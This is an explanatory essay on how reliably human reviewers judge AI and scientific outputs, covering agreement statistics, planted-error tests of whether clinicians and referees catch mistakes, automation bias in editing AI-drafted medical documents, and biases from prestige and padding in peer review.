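The reviewers may also account for part of the gap. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, and kept the preparation short because they wanted independent judgements. Spring Health employed both the researchers and all six VERA-MH clinicians, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated agreement. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, so the feedback sessions did not visibly raise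 agreement, though it might have fallen further without them.

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. Both teams have released their items and ratings, so researchers could separate the effects by asking the psychiatrists to use the 30-item form, and the Spring Health clinicians to use the five-point scales, on the same set of conversations.

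Even with the detailed form, the most common kind of mismatch was for one clinician to choose best practice and the other to choose high potential for harm, which happened in 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs. The most serious fault a clinician finds determines the rating, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. If a chatbot's release depended on one of those ratings, the choice of clinician would determine whether it was approved.

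### Facts and categories

Reviewers can agree almost perfectly about safety when they are told what a safe response must contain. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks. Two experts checked whether each response identified the source of the risk, chose a suitable next action and, where relevant, asked the right question or respected the right constraints. Before the experts discussed their differences, kappa for each check was between 0.97 and 1.00.

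Reference answers do not always have that effect. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) compared model-written accounts of contested events with a factual version and a revisionist version. Five people independently labelled a sample of 30 responses and agreed only moderately (AC1 = 0.56). Many of the flawed responses in the wider study softened or omitted the worst facts without stating anything false, and readers may differ over how much softening is too much.

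An AC1 of 0.56 is also hard to interpret without the raw counts. The same AC1 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56 if the raters had judged half of the responses factual, but to a kappa below 0.1 if they had judged four fifths factual.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both AC1 and kappa for a task that resembles a final check. AI agents analysed how 40 programs handle the replies of the language models they call, and human reviewers then checked the agents' work. Most of it was correct, so the reviewers rarely rejected anything. Across the different checks, AC1 ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, while kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

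The reviewers agreed almost perfectly when they checked which of ten kinds of task a program had given to the model. The scheme had a written rule for each boundary between categories, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.98. Kappa was lowest, at 0.33, when they judged whether a description of what the software should do was free of details about how the existing code did it, although AC1 was 0.92. If the two reviewers rejected descriptions equally often, these values imply that each rejected about 6% of the 537 descriptions, and that when one rejected a description, the other did so only about 37% of the time. An organisation that saw only the AC1 would see high agreement and miss that its reviewers mostly disagreed about which outputs to reject.

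### Preferences between two answers

Developers who train models on human preferences often don't publish how much their annotators agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics, and say such figures are still rare.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reports that annotators who supplied training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group of annotators agreed on about 77%. With two answers in random order, annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

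How ties are counted can change agreement rates considerably. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that people agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons when tie votes were excluded, but only 63% when they were included. Chance agreement falls from 50% to 33% when a tie is added as a third option, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Excluding ties also removes many of the comparisons that people found hard.

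How often annotators agree on which answer is better depends on the pairs of answers they compare as well as on the annotators themselves. The standard RLHF formula uses the difference between two answers' scores to give the probability P that an annotator prefers the better one. Two independent annotators then make the same choice with probability P² + (1 − P)². They would agree on 61% of pairs whose scores are one point apart and 91% of pairs whose scores are three points apart. A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by giving the same annotators easier pairs, although judgments of close pairs may be the most useful for training a reward model.

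Experts choosing between research proposals agree about as often as OpenAI's annotators did. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced AI safety researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals and estimated human agreement at 77%. Baig and colleagues also call this the researchers' accuracy, but they measured it against other researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have produced better research.

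The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they had marked as strongly confident. The 77% therefore also doesn't measure how often two researchers would agree on a random pair of proposals. Baig and colleagues say that both steps were important for reaching high agreement. The steps are reasonable for building a test for models, which needs labels that people trust. A funder deciding how far to trust one expert's choice would need the agreement rate from before the discussion, with the uncertain pairs included. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and more reading time might also have changed the result.

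### When reviewers can see the existing answer

Many organisations measure agreement by asking a person to check labels that a model has already assigned. This takes less work than labelling everything twice, but the person's verdict is not independent.

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reason with legal rules and expense policies. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, classified the mistakes in the answers, and one human reviewer then checked 64 of its classifications. The reviewer could see each classification during the check but was told not to treat it as authoritative.

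The reviewer fully agreed with 46 of the 64 (72%) and partly agreed with the other 18. The reviewer and the model agreed in 57 cases (89%) on the narrower question of whether an answer contained any definite error. Someone summarizing this review could report either percentage as "human agreement", although they are 17 points apart.

Nobody repeated the review with the classifications hidden, so the size of any inflation is unknown. A simple model gives a sense of what is possible. Let d be the share of cases in which the reviewer just accepts the existing label, and a the rate of agreement when the reviewer really judges the case. Then:

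observed agreement = d + (1 − d)a

The observed agreement of 89% would be the true agreement rate if the reviewer never deferred. If the reviewer deferred in half of the cases, the rate in the others would be 78%. If the reviewer deferred in three quarters of them, it would be 56%, not much better than a coin toss. The reviewer corrected some classifications, so they didn't always defer, but the published figures are consistent with their having deferred often.

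Wu and colleagues say that their percentages measure neither accuracy nor agreement between independent people. They kept the model's original classifications in their results instead of adopting the reviewer's proposed changes.

Using two reviewers doesn't remove this problem. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the two reviewers couldn't see each other's labels, but both were checking the same AI output. If both tend to accept the output they are shown, they will agree with each other as well as with the AI. To measure the effect, an organisation can hide the AI's answer on a random sample of items and compare how often reviewers agree with the AI on that sample and on the rest.

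### Noise or professional judgement?

If disagreement is noise, averaging ratings reduces it, and the psychiatrists' results are disappointing but fixable. By the formula for averaged ICCs, averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists like these would raise the pooled ICC from 0.27 to the 0.75 threshold. For boundaries alone, it would take 32 psychiatrists. The Norwegian funders would need a number similar to the pooled figure of nine.

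Jafari and colleagues take the opposite view. They interviewed the three psychiatrists and concluded that each had applied a coherent clinical philosophy. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Rater B asked whether a reply would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and Rater C gave most weight to cultural context. If these differences are legitimate, averaging the scores may produce a label that nobody would defend. When Rater A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, their average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the reply contains a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, which neither rater had said.

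More reviewers would make that average more stable but not more meaningful. A panel of 32 psychiatrists could give a precise estimate of the profession's mean opinion on disclaimers, but the developer would still have to decide whether the chatbot should include one. Strict reminders may put off users who have no other support, while a relaxed approach may leave others unsure what they are talking to. A developer who simply follows the average score makes that choice without anyone having discussed it.

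The evidence for three coherent philosophies is weaker than the paper suggests. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate a clinical outlook from a personal habit. The interviews also took place after the scoring, when people may find tidy reasons for what they did. High scores on the rubric's harm factors mean less harm, but the paper mistakenly reads them as more harm and concludes that Rater C found the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate. Rater C apparently considered the replies safe but inadequate.

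The boundaries factor also had an alpha of −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can produce the same result. If three reviewers each gave every reply their own fixed score, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two of them ranked the replies in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries is 0.09, and its confidence interval lies above zero, so the psychiatrists did agree slightly about which replies were better. They disagreed mostly about how strict to be, which they could have discussed and settled before they started scoring.

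Some of the disagreement in the VERA-MH study looks more like error. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation, and they split two to one on 113 ratings. If all three had been equally likely to be the odd one out, the psychologist would have been outvoted about 38 times, but this happened only 7 times. The counsellors and therapists may have made more mistakes with the form or understood it differently. Disagreement between evenly matched professional philosophies would probably not produce such a lopsided result.

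Having reviewers score the same outputs again some weeks later would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they mostly match their own earlier scores but still differ from their colleagues, the differences are stable and somebody needs to decide between the reviewers' views. If they often contradict themselves, averaging will help. The psychiatrists scored each reply only once, so their study doesn't allow this comparison. Until an organisation has done this test, it should keep the individual scores, because it can't recover them from an average.

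### Comparison with peer review

| What people judged | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts and abstracts | Single-reviewer ICC | 0.34 |
| Norwegian grant applications | Single-reviewer ICC | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Mental health replies, by factor | Single-reviewer ICC | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Journal manuscripts and abstracts | Kappa | 0.17 |
| NeurIPS papers, committee decisions | Kappa | 0.31 to 0.34 |
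| AI analysis of software, reviewers saw the AI's answer | Kappa | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| Responses to physical risks, by field | Kappa | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Simulated suicide-risk conversations | Pooled alpha | 0.77 |
| Contested history | AC1 | 0.56 |
| Early preference labels at OpenAI | Percent agreement | 73% and 77% |
| AI safety research proposals | Percent agreement, after discussion and filtering | 77% (estimated) |
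| Errors in model reasoning, reviewer saw the label | Percent agreement | 89% |

The ICCs are the safest figures to compare, although they still depend on how much the items varied. The psychiatrists' ICCs were about as high as grant reviewers', so such low agreement is fairly normal for experts who give overall quality scores.

Alpha and kappa correct for chance in similar ways, so the 0.77 for suicide-risk conversations is roughly comparable with the 0.17 for journal referees. But the clinicians followed a 30-item form, while referees usually give a general recommendation. The comparison supports using detailed forms, but is weak evidence on whether clinicians are better judges than scientists. The NeurIPS kappas measure agreement between whole committees, so they aren't comparable with figures for individuals.

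AC1 can't be compared with kappa without the underlying counts, and percent agreement means little without the level expected by chance. The 89% for errors in model reasoning should not be ranked with the other figures, because the reviewer had already seen the answer.

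## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A planted-error test is the most direct way to measure how many mistakes get past reviewers, which agreement statistics can't show. The organiser inserts known mistakes into some texts, lets reviewers handle the texts as usual, and counts how many of the mistakes they find.

### Running a planted-error test

The mistakes planted in a test should resemble those the model makes, because a test full of spelling mistakes would not show whether a hospital's reviewers catch wrong doses. An organisation can compare a sample of raw outputs with their sources, list the mistakes it finds, and choose the kinds that would cause harm if reviewers missed them, such as a wrong dose or a procedure that nobody performed.

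Someone who won't be reviewing then adds a mistake to each of a set of correct outputs, preferably only one, because a reviewer who finds a mistake may reject the text and stop reading. The alteration also has to be a real mistake, which can be checked with a method from *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find subtle flaws in machine learning experiments. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. A hospital could do the same with two versions of a letter and leave out any alteration that colleagues don't consider a mistake even after seeing the answer.

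The altered outputs go into the ordinary queue among many unaltered ones. Staff can know that the organisation runs such tests, but not when or on which outputs, because a reviewer who suspects that many outputs are faulty will read more carefully than usual. Somebody must also keep a list of the altered outputs and intercept each one after sign-off so that, for example, an altered dose never reaches a patient.

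The organiser should count a catch only if the reviewer identified the planted mistake. Rejecting a letter for its tone doesn't count. The unaltered outputs need scoring too, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Some unaltered outputs will contain genuine mistakes, so another person should check each flag on them before calling it a false alarm.

### What referees miss

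Godlee, Gale and Martyn ran an early test of this kind at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in 1998. They tested whether referees did better work when they didn't know who the authors were or had to sign their reports. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had accepted, and the average referee commented on two. Neither change helped referees find more weaknesses.

Schroter and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2008. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) reports that the team also removed the authors' names and asked 607 referees to take part. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.05 of the nine major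 errors (29 to 34%) and about 17 to 22% of the minor ones.

These counts understate how well the referees protected the journal. Del Mar and Hoffmann advise a referee who finds a fatal flaw to describe it, say that they haven't reviewed the rest of the paper, and stop. A referee who followed that advice would report only one of the nine errors but still correctly recommend rejection. Houghton notes that some of the referees did recommend rejection before finding all the errors.

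On the other hand, it is easy to find something wrong with a paper that contains nine major errors. If a referee has a 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine is about 5% (0.71⁹). If the paper contains only one error, the chance of missing it is 71%. A letter that is correct apart from one wrong dose is closer to the second case, so even a referee who would almost always have found something wrong with the *BMJ* papers might usually let it through.

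Referees also differed a lot in how many errors they found. The standard deviation for the paper with the lowest average was 1.9 errors, whereas it would have been at most about 1.4 if every referee had been equally good at finding each error. Some of the extra spread may come from referees who stopped early, but an organisation that tests its own staff should still look at individual results as well as the average.

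Houghton reports that training didn't significantly improve the referees' performance. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) found no significant improvement from mentoring either in a smaller trial, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*. They gave 78 trainee neurologists a series of papers with ten planted errors in each, and half of the trainees had a senior colleague to discuss their reviews with. On the last paper, the mentored trainees' reviews scored 3.25 out of 5 for quality and the others' scored 3.06, a difference that could easily be chance. The mentored trainees felt they understood research methods better, although neither group's test scores improved. Only 44 trainees reviewed the last paper, and the researchers scored the general quality of the reviews instead of counting the planted errors each trainee found, so the trial is weak evidence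 about how often reviewers catch errors.

The worst result comes from a machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite it from a survey of peer-review research by their co-author Nihar Shah, but they don't describe the flaw. If all 79 reviews concerned the same few mistakes, the result mainly shows that those mistakes were hard to find. The *BMJ* referees had agreed to take part in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

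Planted errors might be harder to find than ordinary ones, but referees also miss many ordinary errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, human reviewers at three recent machine learning conferences scored between 0.30 and 0.33 on average for identifying critical flaws. That is close to the *BMJ* result, but such scores depend on how complete the list of known flaws is. One of the three conferences was ICLR 2026, where AI may have written about a fifth of the reviews.

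### Errors in drafts written by models

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a similar test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). The doctors saw 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given faulty draft, and only one doctor addressed all four.

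The doctors sent two thirds of the faulty drafts with the error still in them. They sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited another 22 to 32% without fixing the error. If a doctor only softens the opening line and corrects a comma, the log will show an edit, but the patient will still get the wrong advice.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The simulation may even have overstated how well doctors catch errors, because 22% of the drafts were faulty and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. But in practice, doctors often know the patient who is writing, which could help them notice advice that doesn't fit.

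*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that looked at mistakes a model made in actual use. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

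The mistakes in this trial occurred naturally, so they were undoubtedly realistic. But the researchers had to find them first, and any they overlooked are missing from both totals. In a planted-error test, the organiser knows exactly how many mistakes there are to find.

The difference between the two kinds of mistake makes sense given how people read. A clinician who was with the patient can recognise an invented addition from memory. If the draft says that the family received advice about swimming when nobody mentioned it, the sentence stands out because the clinician doesn't remember any such advice.

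When a model expands an abbreviation incorrectly, the error replaces something that belongs in the letter. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the model writes out the wrong one, the sentence is still grammatical and still names a diagnosis where the reader expects one. A clinician who knows what the abbreviation meant may miss the mistake. To notice it, they have to compare the exact words with the original note, and they won't think to do that from a general memory of the visit.

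The trial didn't test this explanation. Clinicians may instead have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because they seemed harmless, in which case 6 of 22 understates what they noticed. A planted-error test could distinguish between the two explanations. The organiser could present the same false diagnosis to reviewers, at random either as an extra sentence or in place of the right diagnosis, then ask whether they had noticed it.

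### How much a small sample can show

Six out of 22 is 27%, but with so few mistakes the clinicians' underlying catch rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. With x mistakes caught out of n, the Wilson method, which works well for small samples, calculates it as:

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For 6 of 22, the part under the square root is 6 × 16 / 22 + 0.96 = 5.32, and its square root is 2.31. The interval is (7.92 ± 4.52) / 25.84, or 13% to 48%.

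| Mistakes caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 22 wrong expansions | 27% | 13% to 48% |
| 18 of 22 unsupported additions | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| 27 of 100 (illustrative) | 27% | 19% to 36% |
| 109 of 400 (illustrative) | 27% | 23% to 32% |

The intervals for expansions and additions don't overlap, so the difference between their catch rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The catch rate for expansions is much less certain. The clinicians may have corrected anywhere from one in seven to nearly half of them.

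The formula also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the model expanded the same abbreviation wrongly in ten letters, or one hurried clinician signed most of the letters, the 22 mistakes provide less information than 22 independent ones would, and the real interval is wider. An organisation planning its own test should therefore spread the planted mistakes over many reviewers and kinds of text. It would need about 100 planted mistakes to estimate the catch rate to within nine percentage points, and about 400 to halve that margin.

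### Evidence that the final records were safe

In the paediatric trial, none of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. If that holds generally, the wrong expansions that got through were mostly a nuisance. Families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups.

The trial found no serious discrepancies in the 58 documents that began as model drafts. When n cases produce no events, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level, which is about 5% for 58 documents. At a 5% rate, a department that discharges 10,000 children a year would have about 500 serious discrepancies, and a sample of 58 documents would still contain none about one time in twenty. Nothing in the trial suggests that the rate is close to that high, but 58 documents are too few to rule it out.

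Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports another encouraging pilot, published in May 2026. For ten weeks, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI-written discharge summaries for their patients every morning. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented details in 2%. They rated 88 summaries harmless, 21 capable of mild harm and one capable of moderate harm, although these ratings add up to 110, not 100. Independent reviewers later concluded that the summary rated capable of moderate harm posed no risk. The doctors' burnout scores also fell.

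These ratings came from the doctors using the summaries, so they cover only the errors those doctors noticed. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 50 errors. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them reports 45, while a careless one who catches 30% reports 15, so the software appears to make a third as many errors when the careless reviewer checks it. Asking reviewers how severe the errors were doesn't solve this, because they can't rate errors they missed.

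Stanford also found that the doctors overestimated how much time the tool saved. They thought it saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the electronic record showed that it saved three at most. The records system logs time automatically but can't log unnoticed errors, so a similar misjudgement about safety would stay hidden unless somebody checked a random sample of all the summaries, including those the doctors had rated harmless, against the patients' charts.

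One of the Stanford doctors found the summaries most helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. Doctors know least about these patients, so she would have had more trouble than usual recognising a false statement from memory.

Larger pilots have relied on the same kind of rating. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, less than 5%, for errors. If the physicians chose which notes to evaluate, they may have chosen the ones they had time to read.

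A high approval rate also can't show on its own whether the outputs were good or the reviewers missed errors. Imperial College London reports that doctors approved 92% of AI-generated discharge summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of summaries written by clinicians. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate and less likely to contain potentially harmful mistakes. The AI summaries may have been better, or their fluent style may have discouraged doctors from looking closely. But clinicians' own summaries contain mistakes too, so a review step that misses some errors could still leave patients better off than before.

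### Edits as evidence of checking

Hospitals often track how much clinicians change AI drafts because the software records it. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 model drafts. A manager who treated any edit as a sign of effective review would have concluded that 83% of the drafts were reviewed effectively, even though most of the wrong expansions remained.

Reviewers' edits include both corrections and stylistic changes. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often change names, doses and test details, but they also turn long paragraphs into lists and move information between headings. An organisation that wants to learn from its edit log first has to separate the corrections from the stylistic changes.

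A draft that gets fewer edits can still contain more mistakes. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tried out AI-written summaries on 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI text than of physician-written text, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. William Small, who led the study, blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from.

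*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how editing changed AI drafts of discharge notes. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors then scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

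| | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The doctors' edits made the notes more concise, but the edited notes scored lower than the raw drafts on completeness and correctness. The doctors probably cut details that the scorers would have kept. They spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note, compared with about 70 seconds for one written by hand.

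The results suggest that the doctors' editing did not noticeably improve correctness, but they are too weak to show that it made the notes worse. The gaps are about a tenth of a point, and each scorer saw every AI draft six times, so the scorers may have come to recognise the drafts. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing of each case, edited and unedited drafts clearly differed only on conciseness. The scorers also agreed poorly about correctness, with an averaged intraclass correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to about 0.18 for a single scorer.

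An average score can also hide an important correction. When the researchers checked the 50 drafts for inventions and omissions, they found one invention, a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That correction barely changes an average over 300 notes, but it matters to the patient. The doctors had an unusual advantage because they had written up the same case by hand earlier in the experiment.

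The audit found omissions in six drafts. To judge whether the omissions mattered, the researchers checked the notes that doctors had written by hand for those cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. They took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It could also mean that doctors and the model tend to omit the same things, in which case a doctor reviewing the draft would be unlikely to notice the omission.

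### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An organisation can roughly estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Two reviewers separately check the same batch and list the errors they find. The estimate depends on how much their lists overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

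Suppose that reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, and that 6 errors are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 errors, which suggests that A catches about 60% of errors in general. If A's 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20. In general:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total by about 6 in either direction, so there could be anywhere from 0 to about 10 unseen errors.

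More seriously, the method assumes that A's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether B found it. If some errors are obvious and others subtle, both reviewers will find mostly the obvious ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would if the assumption held, and the estimate is too low.

If two reviewers check a batch with 40 errors, each might have an 80% chance of catching each of 20 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 13.6 are on both lists. The formula then estimates the total as 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29. Together the reviewers have found about 26 different errors, so they would expect to have missed about 3, but they have actually missed almost 14. The estimate is too low even though they worked separately and did nothing wrong.

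Some errors may be invisible to both reviewers. If the first batch also contained ten wrong expansions that a reviewer could spot only by opening the original notes, and neither reviewer opened them, the lists would still show 12, 10 and 6. The estimate would still be 4 unseen errors, but the true number would be 14.

The estimate can also be too high. If a pharmacist and a physician look for different kinds of error, their findings will overlap little, and the formula will overestimate how many errors they missed. False alarms have the same effect, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one. Someone should therefore confirm every reported error before it goes into the calculation.

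Planted errors can test whether two reviewers miss errors independently. If each misses half of the planted errors, and they do so independently, about a quarter should get past both. If 40% get past both, the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and the organisation should treat any estimate of unseen errors that assumes independence as a minimum. Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors remain. If a reviewer finds 3 of 10 planted errors and 6 genuine ones, the 30% catch rate implies about 20 genuine errors, of which about 14 are still in the text. This estimate will also be too low if the planted errors were easier to notice than the genuine ones.

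## Checking reviewers for systematic bias

A planted-error test shows how many mistakes reviewers miss. With a small change, it can also show whether they miss more when a text sounds confident, looks polished or has a famous name attached.

### Why more reviewers don't remove a bias

Noise scatters reviewers' scores in all directions, while bias pushes them the same way. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, use a simple model of a score:

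score = quality of the item + reviewer's habitual leniency + reviewer's reaction to this item

Averaging reviewers' scores partly cancels differences in their leniency and individual reactions, but it doesn't cancel a preference that they all share. The model can't be used to detect such a preference either, because it counts whatever the scores have in common as quality.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but every reviewer tends to give the longer one an extra half point. Suppose also that each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point.

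| Reviewers per answer | Noise in the average | Bias in the average | Chance that the longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92% |

Without the bias, the chance would be 50% in every row. A larger panel gives the wrong answer more consistently, and its members may take that consistency as a sign that they are right.

### Testing for a bias

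To test for a bias, an organiser keeps the content fixed, randomly varies one irrelevant feature, and compares the reviewers' verdicts. In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to know whether confident wording makes reviewers miss errors. It plants one wrong dose in each of 200 letters and prepares two versions of each, one that states everything confidently and one that hedges with words like "probably". It also prepares both versions of 200 letters that contain no errors. The hospital randomly chooses which version of each letter a reviewer sees, and spreads the letters over several months of ordinary work.

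| | Hedged wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 52 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Sound letters wrongly flagged | 11 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The catch rate is 16 percentage points lower for confident letters. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each based on n letters, is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

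This gives 16 ± 14 points, so confident wording probably does harm, but the effect could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. If false alarms really fell along with the catch rate, reviewers were becoming more accepting in general, though chance could easily produce a difference as small as 11 versus 6.

The random draw is essential. Without it, the letters in which the model hedged might concern more difficult cases than the letters it wrote confidently, and errors in difficult cases are harder to spot anyway.

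### Famous names

Peer review researchers have mostly used this kind of test to study prestige. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few reviews never arrived.

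Seeing authors' names multiplied a reviewer's odds of giving a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive recommendation with the names hidden, showing them would raise that chance to about 35%, 34% or 41%, respectively. Papers with a female author did slightly worse when reviewers saw the names, but the difference was not statistically significant.

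The names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but the two groups' average scores were almost the same. A manager who tracked only the approval rate would not have noticed the bias.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the statistical test behind these results can report a bias that doesn't exist. Tomkins and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that famous authors write better papers, so they used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see the names as a measure of quality. But that measure was noisy, since two such reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, theirs will still tend to be better than other papers with the same score. Reviewers who saw the names could have noticed that difference, and the test would have counted it as bias. In simulations without any bias, the test could report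 one more than half the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. Reviewers who saw the names had also seen them when bidding for papers, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in a paper. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the bias was absent.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institution. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the three main groups, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or neither, depending on the group.

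| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Early-career researcher | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to say that the data supported the conclusions and that the figures and tables were appropriate, so the name affected their judgement even of things they could check on the page.

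An editor already knows who wrote a paper and asks a referee for an opinion on what it contains. If the referee's verdict also reflects the author's name, the editor counts the same evidence twice. This is a problem even if a laureate's papers are better on average, in which case a busy reader could sensibly use the name to choose what to read.

The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so everyday effects are probably smaller. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, where reviewers officially don't know who wrote a paper but can often find out if it is already online. Scores rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions whether or not a public version existed before review, but slightly more steeply when one did. Across the whole range of reputations, the extra rise was only about 0.06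 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It was concentrated among borderline papers, where a small difference in score can change the decision.

That result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Authors who post their papers early may differ from those who don't, many reviewers may never have looked up the authors, and AI probably wrote some of the reviews. An earlier analysis of 5,027 ICLR papers, *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021), found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the conference began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. This fits a prestige bias, although other things may also have changed over that period.

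### Padding

Goldberg and colleagues tested how padding, which is common in model outputs, affects the way people rate a review. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022 and lengthened each without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

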